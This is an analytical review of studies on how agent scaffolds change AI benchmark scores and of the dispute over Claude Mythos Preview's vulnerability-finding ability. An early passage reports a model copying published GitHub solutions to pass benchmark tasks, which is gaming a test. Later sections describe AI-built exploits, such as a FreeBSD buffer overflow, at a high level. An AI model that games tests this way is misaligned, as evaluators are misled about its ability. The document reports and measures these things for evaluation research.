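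The gaps were small partly because the tasks had become easy. A model that already solves 96% of them can't gain much from a better scaffold. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of more than 20 percentage points, but GLM-5.3 still did almost equally well in both.

While preparing the new version of the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. A scaffold with internet access could therefore raise a model's score on the original benchmark without making the model any better at programming. It is unknown whether this contributed to the 9.5 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained on that benchmark from a change of scaffold. The new version prevents such copying by cutting off network access during the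 task.

### The GAIA study

GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions, with three attempts at each. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and analysis plan before collecting any data.

The first scaffold was a ReAct loop. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater, the model served as a planner that divided the task into parts, an actor that carried them out, and a rater that reviewed the work. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan before it could use any tools, then carried the plan out.

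The largest effects appeared on the 86 harder questions, known as Level 2. The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

| Model | Failed runs counted as wrong | Runs hit by a software fault left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The two columns differ because Anthropic's web tool sometimes returned an error code that the testing software couldn't read, which ended the attempt. This mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. With those attempts left out, Opus 4.7 answered 84% correctly in Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% in ReAct.

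Counting the lost runs as wrong assumes that Opus would have failed all of them. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the others, which is probably too generous because a web page had failed to load in the lost runs. The real gap is therefore likely between 14 and 28 points.

The smaller gaps in the table may be mostly chance. Each gap is the best of three scores minus the worst, so noise will usually make it greater than zero even if the scaffolds are equally good. If each score had an independent standard error of 3 points, three equally good scaffolds would show an average gap of about 5 points. GPT-5.5's gap of 6 is hardly larger than that.

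ReAct also had different tools. It used a browser that keeps its state from page to page, while the other two scaffolds used a web search tool and a text editor. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of planning with the effect of the tools. Comparing the two planning scaffolds with each other is cleaner, and those results depend on the model. Gemini scored 86% at Level 2 when it planned everything first and 75% in Planner-Actor-Rater. Even on the easier questions, Haiku scored only 23% when it planned everything first, well below its score in either of the other scaffolds.

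Starace had planned to let the models reason before answering but switched this off in every run because costs in the pilot were unpredictable. Someone using these models for difficult work would normally leave reasoning on. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, so the study may overstate how much planning scaffolds help in ordinary use.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

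The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton University, reports the accuracy and cost of many models on a range of agent benchmarks. It usually runs each model in two scaffolds, one made for the benchmark and a general-purpose one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. A model's two scores sometimes differ greatly. On a small set of programming tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold for programming, and 34% in the general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, respectively.

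Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's results for 18 models in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?*. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100. They estimate that the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress.

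They also tested whether models or scaffolds explain more of the variation in accuracy. They first predicted each score, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price, which explained about 52% of the variation. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved this prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

This result adjusts for price, which reduces the credit given to models. Suppose a strong model costs ten times as much to run as a weak one and scores 20 points higher. If scores generally rise by 20 points for each tenfold increase in price, the analysis would attribute the whole difference to price and none to the model. By contrast, a scaffold that wastes tokens looks bad even if it solves just as many tasks, because it solves fewer than its price would predict. The finding is therefore compatible with the coding studies in which scaffolds changed cost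 much more than success.

The general-purpose scaffold also affects the answer, since most of the comparisons use it as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many of the other scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools. Most scaffolds in the data appear on only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell a good scaffold from one that suits a particular test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* explains that, in data of this kind, telling them apart depends on the few scaffolds that appear on several benchmarks.

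Rankings of models also often changed with the scaffold. On HAL's version of GAIA, two models chosen at random had only a 58% chance of keeping the same order after a change of scaffold, compared with 50% if the two rankings were unrelated. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the order stayed largely the same.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang and colleagues argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, among leading models of comparable ability, performance often depends more on the scaffold than on the model. They say an experiment with long tasks and comparable models would refute this if scores varied more between models than between scaffolds.

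Their test is a ratio,

$$R = \frac{\text{average over models of } \mathrm{Var}_{\text{scaffolds}}(\text{score})}{\text{average over scaffolds of } \mathrm{Var}_{\text{models}}(\text{score})}.$$

The numerator is the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds, averaged over the models. The denominator is the variance across models within each scaffold, averaged over the scaffolds. A ratio above 1 supports the thesis.

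Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks, twice each.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The ratio of 7.8 strongly supports the thesis, but the experiment's design made a high ratio likely. Zhang and colleagues chose models with almost the same scores on a coding leaderboard, so the ratio's denominator was bound to be small. They also deliberately gave the minimal scaffold no retries after a failed tool call, no checks on the model's work and no way to shorten a long record. Without that scaffold, the ratio falls to about 3.3.

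They also report that pairs of models swapped ranks in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. The models' scores are so close that chance could easily produce such reversals. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200.

Other published scores allow the same calculation for different models and tasks. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks: TUA-Bench (general command-line use), ALE-CLI (professional work) and Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks). *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on multilingual office tasks.

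| Test | Models and scaffolds | Ratio $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, programming | 3 × 3 | 7.8 |
| The same, without the minimal scaffold | 3 × 2 | 3.3 |
| ALE-CLI | 5 × 4 | 1.1 |
| TUA-Bench | 5 × 4 | 1.0 |
| PolyWorkBench | 8 × 4 | 0.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 3 × 3 | 0.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 × 4 | 0.1 |

The scaffold clearly matters more than the model only in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. On three of the other tests, models and scaffolds matter about equally, and on the remaining two the model matters far more. Random variation adds to both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio and pulls it towards 1, so the figures near 1 are weak evidence either way.

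Some of these models differ widely in ability. On Terminal-Bench 4, for instance, DeepSeek V4 Pro never solved more than 10% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra solved about half or more. Defenders of the thesis could object that such models are not comparable. But the ratio is still below 1 when only the two strongest models on that benchmark, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, are kept (0.7), or only the two closest models on SWE-Bench Pro V2 (0.8). Each of these ratios rests on only two models.

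The objection also exposes a weakness in the thesis. If researchers compare only models that perform alike, they will find that the choice of model makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues concede that "comparable" has no firm definition yet, and that the leaderboards people use to judge whether models are comparable also depend on scaffolds.

Evidence from public leaderboards points the other way, but it covers models of very different strength. Bulut finds that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, models account for 88% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 8%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 4%. On SWE-bench Verified, there were 15 cases in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds. The models' order changed between scaffolds in 2 of those cases, and both times the models were close.

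The ratio also can't show when a good match between model and scaffold matters more than either one alone. Wang and colleagues prove that the interaction between model and scaffold adds equally to both lines, so whether $R$ is above 1 depends only on the average effects of models and of scaffolds. The results for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4 illustrate this problem.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
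|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% |
| Pi | 30% | 60% |

Claude leads by 8 points in OpenHands and trails by 30 in Pi. Choosing a model for Pi based on OpenHands results would be a serious mistake. Each score comes from a single attempt at 63 tasks, so the 8-point lead could easily be chance, but the 30-point gap is very unlikely to be.

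Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that a comparison of models should name the scaffold. Several of these tests also fit their weaker claim that scaffolds often matter about as much as models, but not the claim that scaffolds usually matter more than models.

### How bad the weakest scaffold is

The gap between the best and worst scaffold depends on which scaffolds the researchers include, and this seems to explain much of the disagreement. For example, two studies of GPT-5 in Codex got different results. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex and 33.9% in mini-swe-agent. METR found no advantage for Codex over Triframe with the same model. The studies also used different tasks, but Codex has less room to outperform a well-developed scaffold like Triframe.

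Several of the largest gaps come from comparisons in which one scaffold was poor. The general-purpose scaffold on HAL was far behind on programming tasks, and the minimal scaffold in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues was poor by design. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a customer-service test in which ReAct was the worst of four scaffolds for all three models, and GPT-4o's score changed by 27 points, or 4 of 15 tasks. However, METR's version of ReAct tied with Claude Code, so the name alone is weak evidence of how good an implementation is.

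Simple scaffolds can perform well. With only a command line, mini-swe-agent did nearly as well as OpenCode on SWE-Bench Pro V2, and GPT-6 Astra got its best Terminal-Bench 4 score in Pi, a scaffold with just four tools.

Li, Zhou and colleagues read the records of individual runs to find out what went wrong. The models could usually fix their own errors if the scaffold reported the failure in a form they could use. In one task, Kimi K3 had to move the text in an image to the left. It started an image editor with a script that lacked a closing command, so the editor kept waiting for input. Pi sets no time limit on commands by default, and the model hadn't set one either, so the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and failed.

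Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, which stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model worked out that its script never closed the editor, checked that the image had already been saved, and finished in 11 minutes. Across two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in Pi ended with a command that never returned.

OpenHands had a different weakness. It ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, which happened in 55 runs. In 48 of them, Kimi kept sending an edit request without the text to insert. Small design choices like these can lower a score a lot, and a developer could fix some of them in an afternoon.

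Some failures in these comparisons are not evidence about the scaffold's design. On Terminal-Bench 4, service interruptions at the model provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi, and Li, Zhou and colleagues counted those runs as failures. They argue that a resilient scaffold should recover from such interruptions, but fewer interruptions would also have raised Pi's score.

### Different kinds of task

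How much a scaffold matters seems to depend on the kind of task, but not simply on whether the task is coding. Scaffolds have small effects in the coding studies and large ones on GAIA, which involves research on the web. Terminal-Bench 4 is a clear exception to this pattern. Claude Opus 5's scores there differ by 27 points across the four scaffolds, compared with 10 on ALE-CLI and 7 on TUA-Bench with the same scaffolds.

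In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open-weight models on three kinds of programming work, using two scaffolds, mini-swe-agent and the more complex OpenCode. OpenCode mainly helped weaker models when the task was to fix a reported bug. On more open-ended tasks, such as building a whole program, it helped stronger models more, because weaker ones couldn't make good use of its extra features.

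Adding features didn't always help on the open-ended work. Hu and colleagues added parts to mini-swe-agent one at a time and found that better file tools and helpers designed for the task gave the steadiest gains. Automatically shortening the record and adding general-purpose helpers sometimes made results worse. The best combination raised two models' scores by 6 and 7 points.

In tests of safe behaviour, scaffolds have a small average effect for a different reason. A scaffold can make one model safer and another less safe, and these effects can cancel out in the average. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) analyses about 60,000 results, in which the type of scaffold explains around 0.5% of the variance and the model 1.5%. The paper warns that this does not prove scaffolds are harmless, because the effects in individual cases were largely unpredictable from the average.

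### Models trained inside one scaffold

A company can train a model inside its own scaffold, so that the model learns to use the scaffold's tools. Gundlach and colleagues suggest this might explain why Claude models did so well in Claude Code on one HAL benchmark, though they say they can't show this with their data.

On PolyWorkBench, Claude Opus 4.8 did best in its own developer's scaffold, but GPT-5.5 did not. Claude scored 92% in Claude Code, 81% in the next best scaffold and 70% in Codex. GPT-5.5 did slightly better in a third-party scaffold (84%) than in OpenAI's Codex (81%). Each score is the best run for that combination of model and scaffold, so small differences are unreliable.

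Li, Zhou and colleagues found a similar split. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of their three benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it by 8 points on the third. Codex was never the best for GPT. METR found no advantage for either company's scaffold, so training inside a scaffold can't be a general explanation of large gaps.

Running a model in its developer's own scaffold may make its results more consistent without improving its best result. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave agents 36 AI research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code varied less from run to run in their developers' own scaffolds than in Claude Code, but their best results out of three attempts and the order of the models hardly changed. Average scores could therefore show a benefit that the best of several attempts would not.

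Polar, a training experiment that Li, Zhou and colleagues cite, provides more direct evidence. It used reinforcement learning to train one model through several scaffolds. The model gained 22.6 points in Codex but only 0.6 in Qwen Code, the scaffold made by the model's own developer. This suggests that part of the gap between scaffolds comes from the model's unfamiliarity with some of them, which further training can remove.

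### Limits on time, tokens and reasoning

A fixed budget can make a slow scaffold look weak. In the study by Vats and Golev, Qwen reached OpenHands' 40-turn limit in 8 of 50 attempts, and MiniMax reached it in 9. OpenCode had no turn limit but had the same 15-minute deadline, which ended 5 of its runs with Qwen and 10 with MiniMax. Higher limits might have turned some of these failures into successes and changed the gaps between scaffolds.

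METR's second run, the best test of this explanation, is evidence against it, because giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely affected the result. But that run covered only one model and one scaffold, and some other studies had much tighter limits. Hu and colleagues, for example, cut the number of steps on the program-building tasks from the benchmark's standard 1,000 to 300 to save money. That leaves less time for a scaffold to benefit from spending its early steps on planning.

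Reasoning settings also differed. Starace and Hu and colleagues switched reasoning off and found sizeable effects from scaffolds that add planning or structure, while Dan and colleagues used the highest reasoning settings and found small effects for two of three models. This would be expected if reasoning and scaffolds partly substitute for each other. But Li, Zhou and colleagues asked for high reasoning effort in every run and still found very large gaps, so this can only be part of the explanation.

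The choice of scaffold can greatly change what an agent costs to run, even when success is equal. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, and it scored 8 points higher in Pi. A study that reports only success would understate how much this choice matters to someone paying for the agent. If a study reports only success per dollar, readers can't tell whether a scaffold with a low score costs more or solves fewer tasks.

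### Whether stronger models depend less on scaffolds

If capable models can manage their own work, scaffolds should matter less as models improve. Some results support this. According to Li, Zhou and colleagues, *Harness-Bench* (2026) found that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold. Hu and colleagues found that on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, OpenHands beat mini-swe-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with a stronger model.

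Starace predicted this pattern for GAIA but found it only on the easier questions. Excluding runs affected by the software fault, the gap on those questions fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, the strongest of the three models. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively.

Part of the conflict comes from measuring gaps in percentage points, which shrink near either end of the scale. If a better scaffold raises the log-odds of success by 0.5 for every model, a model that solves 50% of the tasks gains 12 points, while one that solves 97% gains about 1 and so seems to depend less on the scaffold. On harder tasks, the weak model may be the one near an end of the scale. If it solves 3% of them, it gains about 2 points.

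This accounts for much of the difference between Inkling and Kimi K3 on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Inkling's gap of 7.5 points is more than four times Kimi's 1.7, but the gaps are fairly similar in log-odds, at 0.72 and 0.57. Kimi's log-odds gap is also uncertain because Kimi failed so few tasks.

The limits of the scoring scale can't explain every case. On PolyWorkBench, Claude Opus 4.8's scores differed by 22.5 points between scaffolds and GLM-5.1's by less than 1, though both models' scores had plenty of room to rise or fall. Scores for GPT-5.5, another strong model, differed by only about 4 points. These results don't suggest that models depend steadily less on their scaffolds as they get stronger.

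How much help a model needs from its scaffold may depend more on its habits than on its overall strength. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its commands in Pi, so it was less likely to need the protection that Pi lacks. Kimi K3 made more malformed requests and did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. A newer model with different habits could need more help than the model it replaces, even if it is better at the tasks themselves. Starace therefore recommends that evaluators run at least one alternative scaffold, particularly when testing a capable model on hard tasks.

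## Evidence from bug-finding systems in real use

Nobody has a list of the undiscovered flaws in an operating system or a web browser, so researchers can't count what a system misses there as they can in a controlled experiment, where they know the right answers. Companies that search such software mostly publish what they found, so people can dispute whether the model or the scaffold was responsible for the results. One such dispute began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public.

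### Anthropic's findings

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's scaffold as simple. The team put a program and its source code in a container with no internet access, started Claude Code with Mythos Preview, and gave it a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to test suspected vulnerabilities, and wrote a report if it found one.

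The researchers spread the search out by first having the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then worked through the files, starting with the most promising. Another copy checked the reports and dropped the trivial ones. For memory errors, a conventional tool, AddressSanitizer, confirmed that a crash was real.

Anthropic reported thousands of serious flaws but described only a few, because over 99% were still unpatched. The best known was a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service of the FreeBSD operating system. The service copied login data from an incoming packet into a 128-byte area of memory that already held 32 bytes. That left room for 96 bytes, but the only length check allowed 400, so an attacker could write up to 304 bytes past the end. Mythos Preview found the flaw and built a working attack that gave someone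 with no account on the server complete control of it. The attack was too long for one request, so the model split it across six.

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another free operating system, was subtler. An attacker could crash the machine by sending a number so far outside the expected range that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around, making two comparisons true that should never both be true. Anthropic found the flaw after about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, which together cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. The successful run cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

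They also report that the model found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely. It did build attacks that let an ordinary user take over a Linux machine.

### Earlier Claude models in the same set-up

Anthropic's best evidence about the model itself comes from two tests that it also gave to earlier models. One started from known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. According to the Help Net Security article *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, this test allowed five attempts at each of 50 flaws, with the browser's sandbox and some other defences removed. The other test ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale.

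| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working Firefox exploits | 2 | 181 |
| Crashes in the two mildest tiers | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Complete control of the program (tier 5) | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced a little over twice as many mild crashes as Opus 4.6, but about 90 times as many working Firefox exploits. Anthropic says it kept the set-up the same, and if so, a better scaffold can't explain the gain. Some of the gain could still come from an interaction between model and scaffold, if Mythos Preview suited this scaffold especially well.

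Anthropic designed and ran both tests itself. It gives no results for Opus 4.6 on the searches that found the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws, so those searches don't show that an older model would have missed the flaws. Carlini and colleagues do give a partial comparison for the FreeBSD exploit. They mention that an outside company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance.

### AISLE's claim

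AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes security flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, argued that the advantage in this field is "the system, not the model". In his view, most of the value comes from choosing where to look, checking the results and earning the trust of the software's maintainers, and many models can do the rest.

Fort gave eight small or cheap models the FreeBSD function that contained the flaw and some context about where the function's data came from. All eight recognised the overflow. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses 3.6 billion of its roughly 20 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

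The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for the models. Only GPT-OSS-120b identified the whole chain of errors, and Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw well, classified the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concludes that no single model is best at security work. But the models all received the same code and the same kind of prompt, with almost no scaffold, so the differences in their results are also evidence that the choice of model matters.

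### Isolated code and hints

Fort gave the models a single function from a kernel with millions of lines of code, so they didn't have to search for the relevant code, and the OpenBSD prompt even suggested that they consider wraparound. Fort acknowledges both points and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Fort argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in the same way. That may be true, but a scaffold would have to pick out the right function without knowing the answer, and Fort didn't test that step.

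The models also didn't build exploits. Fort asked them how they would fit the attack into the limited space, and none proposed splitting it across several requests as Mythos Preview had. Some suggested other methods that looked plausible, but Fort didn't test them. Fort accepts that building exploits may depend more on having a leading model, but argues that defenders need to build exploits less often than they need to find and fix flaws.

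### What the false-alarm rate would mean on a whole codebase

After Fort's article appeared, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran both the patched and unpatched versions through the models three times each and published the results, which are complete for six of the models.

| Model | Flagged the flawed version | Flagged the patched version |
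|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

Suppose a detector with these overall rates checks a codebase of 10,000 functions, five of which have real flaws. It flags all five. It also flags two thirds of the other 9,995, or about 6,663. The chance that a flagged function is really flawed is

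$$\frac{5}{5 + 6663} \approx 0.00075,$$

or about 1 in 1,330. At 15 minutes per report, one person would need about 40 working weeks to check them all. For even half of the reports to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from two in three to about one in 2,000.

The figure is probably better for ordinary code, because a freshly patched function still looks a lot like a vulnerable one, and most functions in a codebase don't copy an attacker's data into a small buffer. The total also combines models with very different results. GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in three trials, but three are too few to show that it rarely would. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 63% would get all three right about one time in 20.

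Fort responds that false alarms are why a model needs a good system around it. If each further check kept every real flaw and removed nine tenths of the false alarms, three checks would reduce 6,663 false alarms to about seven. But this works only if the checks make different mistakes. Three of the six models were wrong about the patched function every time, so asking one of those models again would not have helped.

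### AISLE's test without steering

AISLE's next test addressed the main objection. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes nano-analyzer, a scanner of about 1,700 lines of Python that uses a cheap model and doesn't tell it which function to examine. For each file in a codebase, the model writes a short security briefing, uses it to look for bugs, and then reviews each suspected bug several times. It can search the rest of the code for a word or phrase, but it can't run any code.

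Fort ran six models in this scanner on the whole FreeBSD file, which has 1,653 lines. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the patched file in 1 of 18. Only three of the six had complete results in the earlier test, so the two tests' totals aren't directly comparable. For those three models, detections fell from 9 of 9 to 6 of 9, and false alarms fell from 4 of 9 to 1 of 9. The figure of 1 in 18 also can't replace 12 in 18 in the calculation above, because it leaves out false reports of other flaws in the same file.

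Fort then scanned the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, using GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own checks. Fort reviewed the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, with the help of coding assistants. Several were real, including a roughly 26-year-old memory error whose severity FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed another bug and prepared a fix. All of AISLE's scans and tests that weekend cost under $100 in model fees.

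This is good evidence that a cheap model in a simple scaffold can find new bugs in heavily studied code without being told where they are. It doesn't show that the scanner matches Mythos Preview. Fort does not report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw with it, and expects it to miss many of the flaws that AISLE's full system has found.

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent test of the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model. The scanner reported 30 flaws, only one of them real, and missed the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had found. The miss was bad luck, since the same model caught the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the file. The false alarms were a more lasting problem because they left people with many reports to check. A further stage, which asked the model whether an attacker could reach each reported flaw, cut the 30 reports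 to five. When clearbluejar gave this stage a correct report of the FreeBSD flaw, the stage kept it in all five trials.

### Other attempts to find the same flaws

Two more companies that sell code-scanning products, Semgrep and Vidoc Security, tested publicly available models on the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws. In Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026), each model received a whole file and a simple prompt to find the vulnerability. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a scaffold in which the model first divided the file into pieces, and a separate agent examined each one. The table counts a run as a success if the model's main finding was the right flaw, even if Semgrep judged the explanation incomplete.

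| Flaw and model | Whole file (Semgrep) | File in pieces (Vidoc) |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

The two companies ran few trials and graded them separately, but the results support both sides of the dispute. With a better scaffold, Opus 4.6 went from no successes to six out of six, but the same scaffold didn't improve GPT-5.4's results on the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc also reports that neither model fully identified the FFmpeg flaw in Anthropic's announcement, and that Vidoc didn't try to build exploits.

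*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared three models, using the same scaffold, on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Each model received the right file but no hint about the flaw, and made three attempts per task. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier for Opus 4, which was a year older, so that score may be weak evidence about newer Claude models. Kimi K2's result is more informative, because the model had recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time when Fort showed it the function, but never found the flaw when it had to search the file. However, each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes, so the models did far less searching than in Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD.

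More elaborate scaffolds can get better results from cheap models. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that its scaffold, running the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, found a flaw in the cryptography library wolfSSL that Mythos Preview had already found. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39.

The most useful test of AISLE's claim is in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), which used a real codebase whose vulnerabilities were not yet public, so models couldn't have memorised them. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran four models with a minimal prompt, then with a detailed security prompt and a map of how the program's functions call one another. They scored each run by the number of vulnerabilities found, giving more weight to serious ones.

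| Model | Gain from the richer scaffold |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (small, open weights) | 86% |
| GLM-5.1 (mid-sized, open weights) | 36% |
| Composer 2.5 (cheap, strong) | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 (leading) | 2% |

The 2% gain is within the normal variation between runs. Better scaffolding therefore helped weaker models most and narrowed the gap in finding flaws, as Fort would predict. In a wider comparison of 24 combinations of model and software, strong cheap models found about as much as leading ones at roughly a tenth of the cost, though leading models made fewer false reports. These figures come from one codebase in one programming language, but the gains were in the same direction on part of CyberGym, a benchmark of publicly known vulnerabilities. The study measures how well models find flaws, not how well they build exploits, which is where Anthropic reported its largest gains.

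### Epoch AI's assessment

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence two months after the announcement in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It assessed finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities and reached a different conclusion about each.

Epoch AI's cybersecurity index supports Anthropic's findings on exploits. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, including official tests on simulated networks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had found the two models nearly equal, partly because they used a weaker, early version of Mythos Preview or benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The index combines scores from different scaffolds, including some scores from Anthropic, so it doesn't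 isolate the model as cleanly as Anthropic's Firefox test, but it shows that the jump in exploit-building wasn't limited to one company's tests.

Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery much less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, published vulnerabilities rated high or critical were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. This rise coincided with Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, which came with up to $100 million in usage credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on running them. Anthropic's May 2026 update on Project Glasswing reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. The same doubt applies to this result, because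 the update doesn't report how much searching was done with each model.

The file-transfer program curl is the best-known counterexample. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, received a Mythos report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and the curl security team judged one to be a real vulnerability of low severity, one an ordinary bug and three false alarms. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any mistakes. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concludes that there is no evidence that Mythos finds more than earlier AI tools did. But as he acknowledges, curl had already been searched with those tools and the easier bugs had been fixed, so a short list was likely however good Mythos was.

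Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview a large advance in building exploits, but thinks its advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. This seems right, and it means Anthropic and AISLE were partly arguing about different abilities. Fort's tests challenge the idea that only a leading model can find such flaws, but they have little bearing on the evidence about exploits.

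### Commercial interests and competing counts

Each company profits if readers accept its account. Anthropic sells access to its models. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Customers would pay that only for work that cheaper models can't do. AISLE sells a system that works with models from many developers, so it benefits if customers think the system matters more than the model.

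In its later replies, AISLE compared public credits for discoveries. *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* credits each company with three FreeBSD vulnerabilities in April 2026, and elsewhere AISLE counts five for itself and one for Anthropic in a release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. These discoveries are real achievements but weak evidence about models, because the counts don't adjust for how long each company searched and Anthropic was still holding back most of its findings. AISLE has also used Anthropic's models, among others, in its own system, so its credits can't show how well the system would do without a leading model.

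### What field reports can show

Field reports can show more convincingly than any benchmark score that a system works on real targets, because maintainers can confirm and fix the flaws it finds. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 findings from its open-source scans to maintainers, who had patched 629. But the scans also included other Claude models, and the counts don't show how the same scaffold would have done with a different model.

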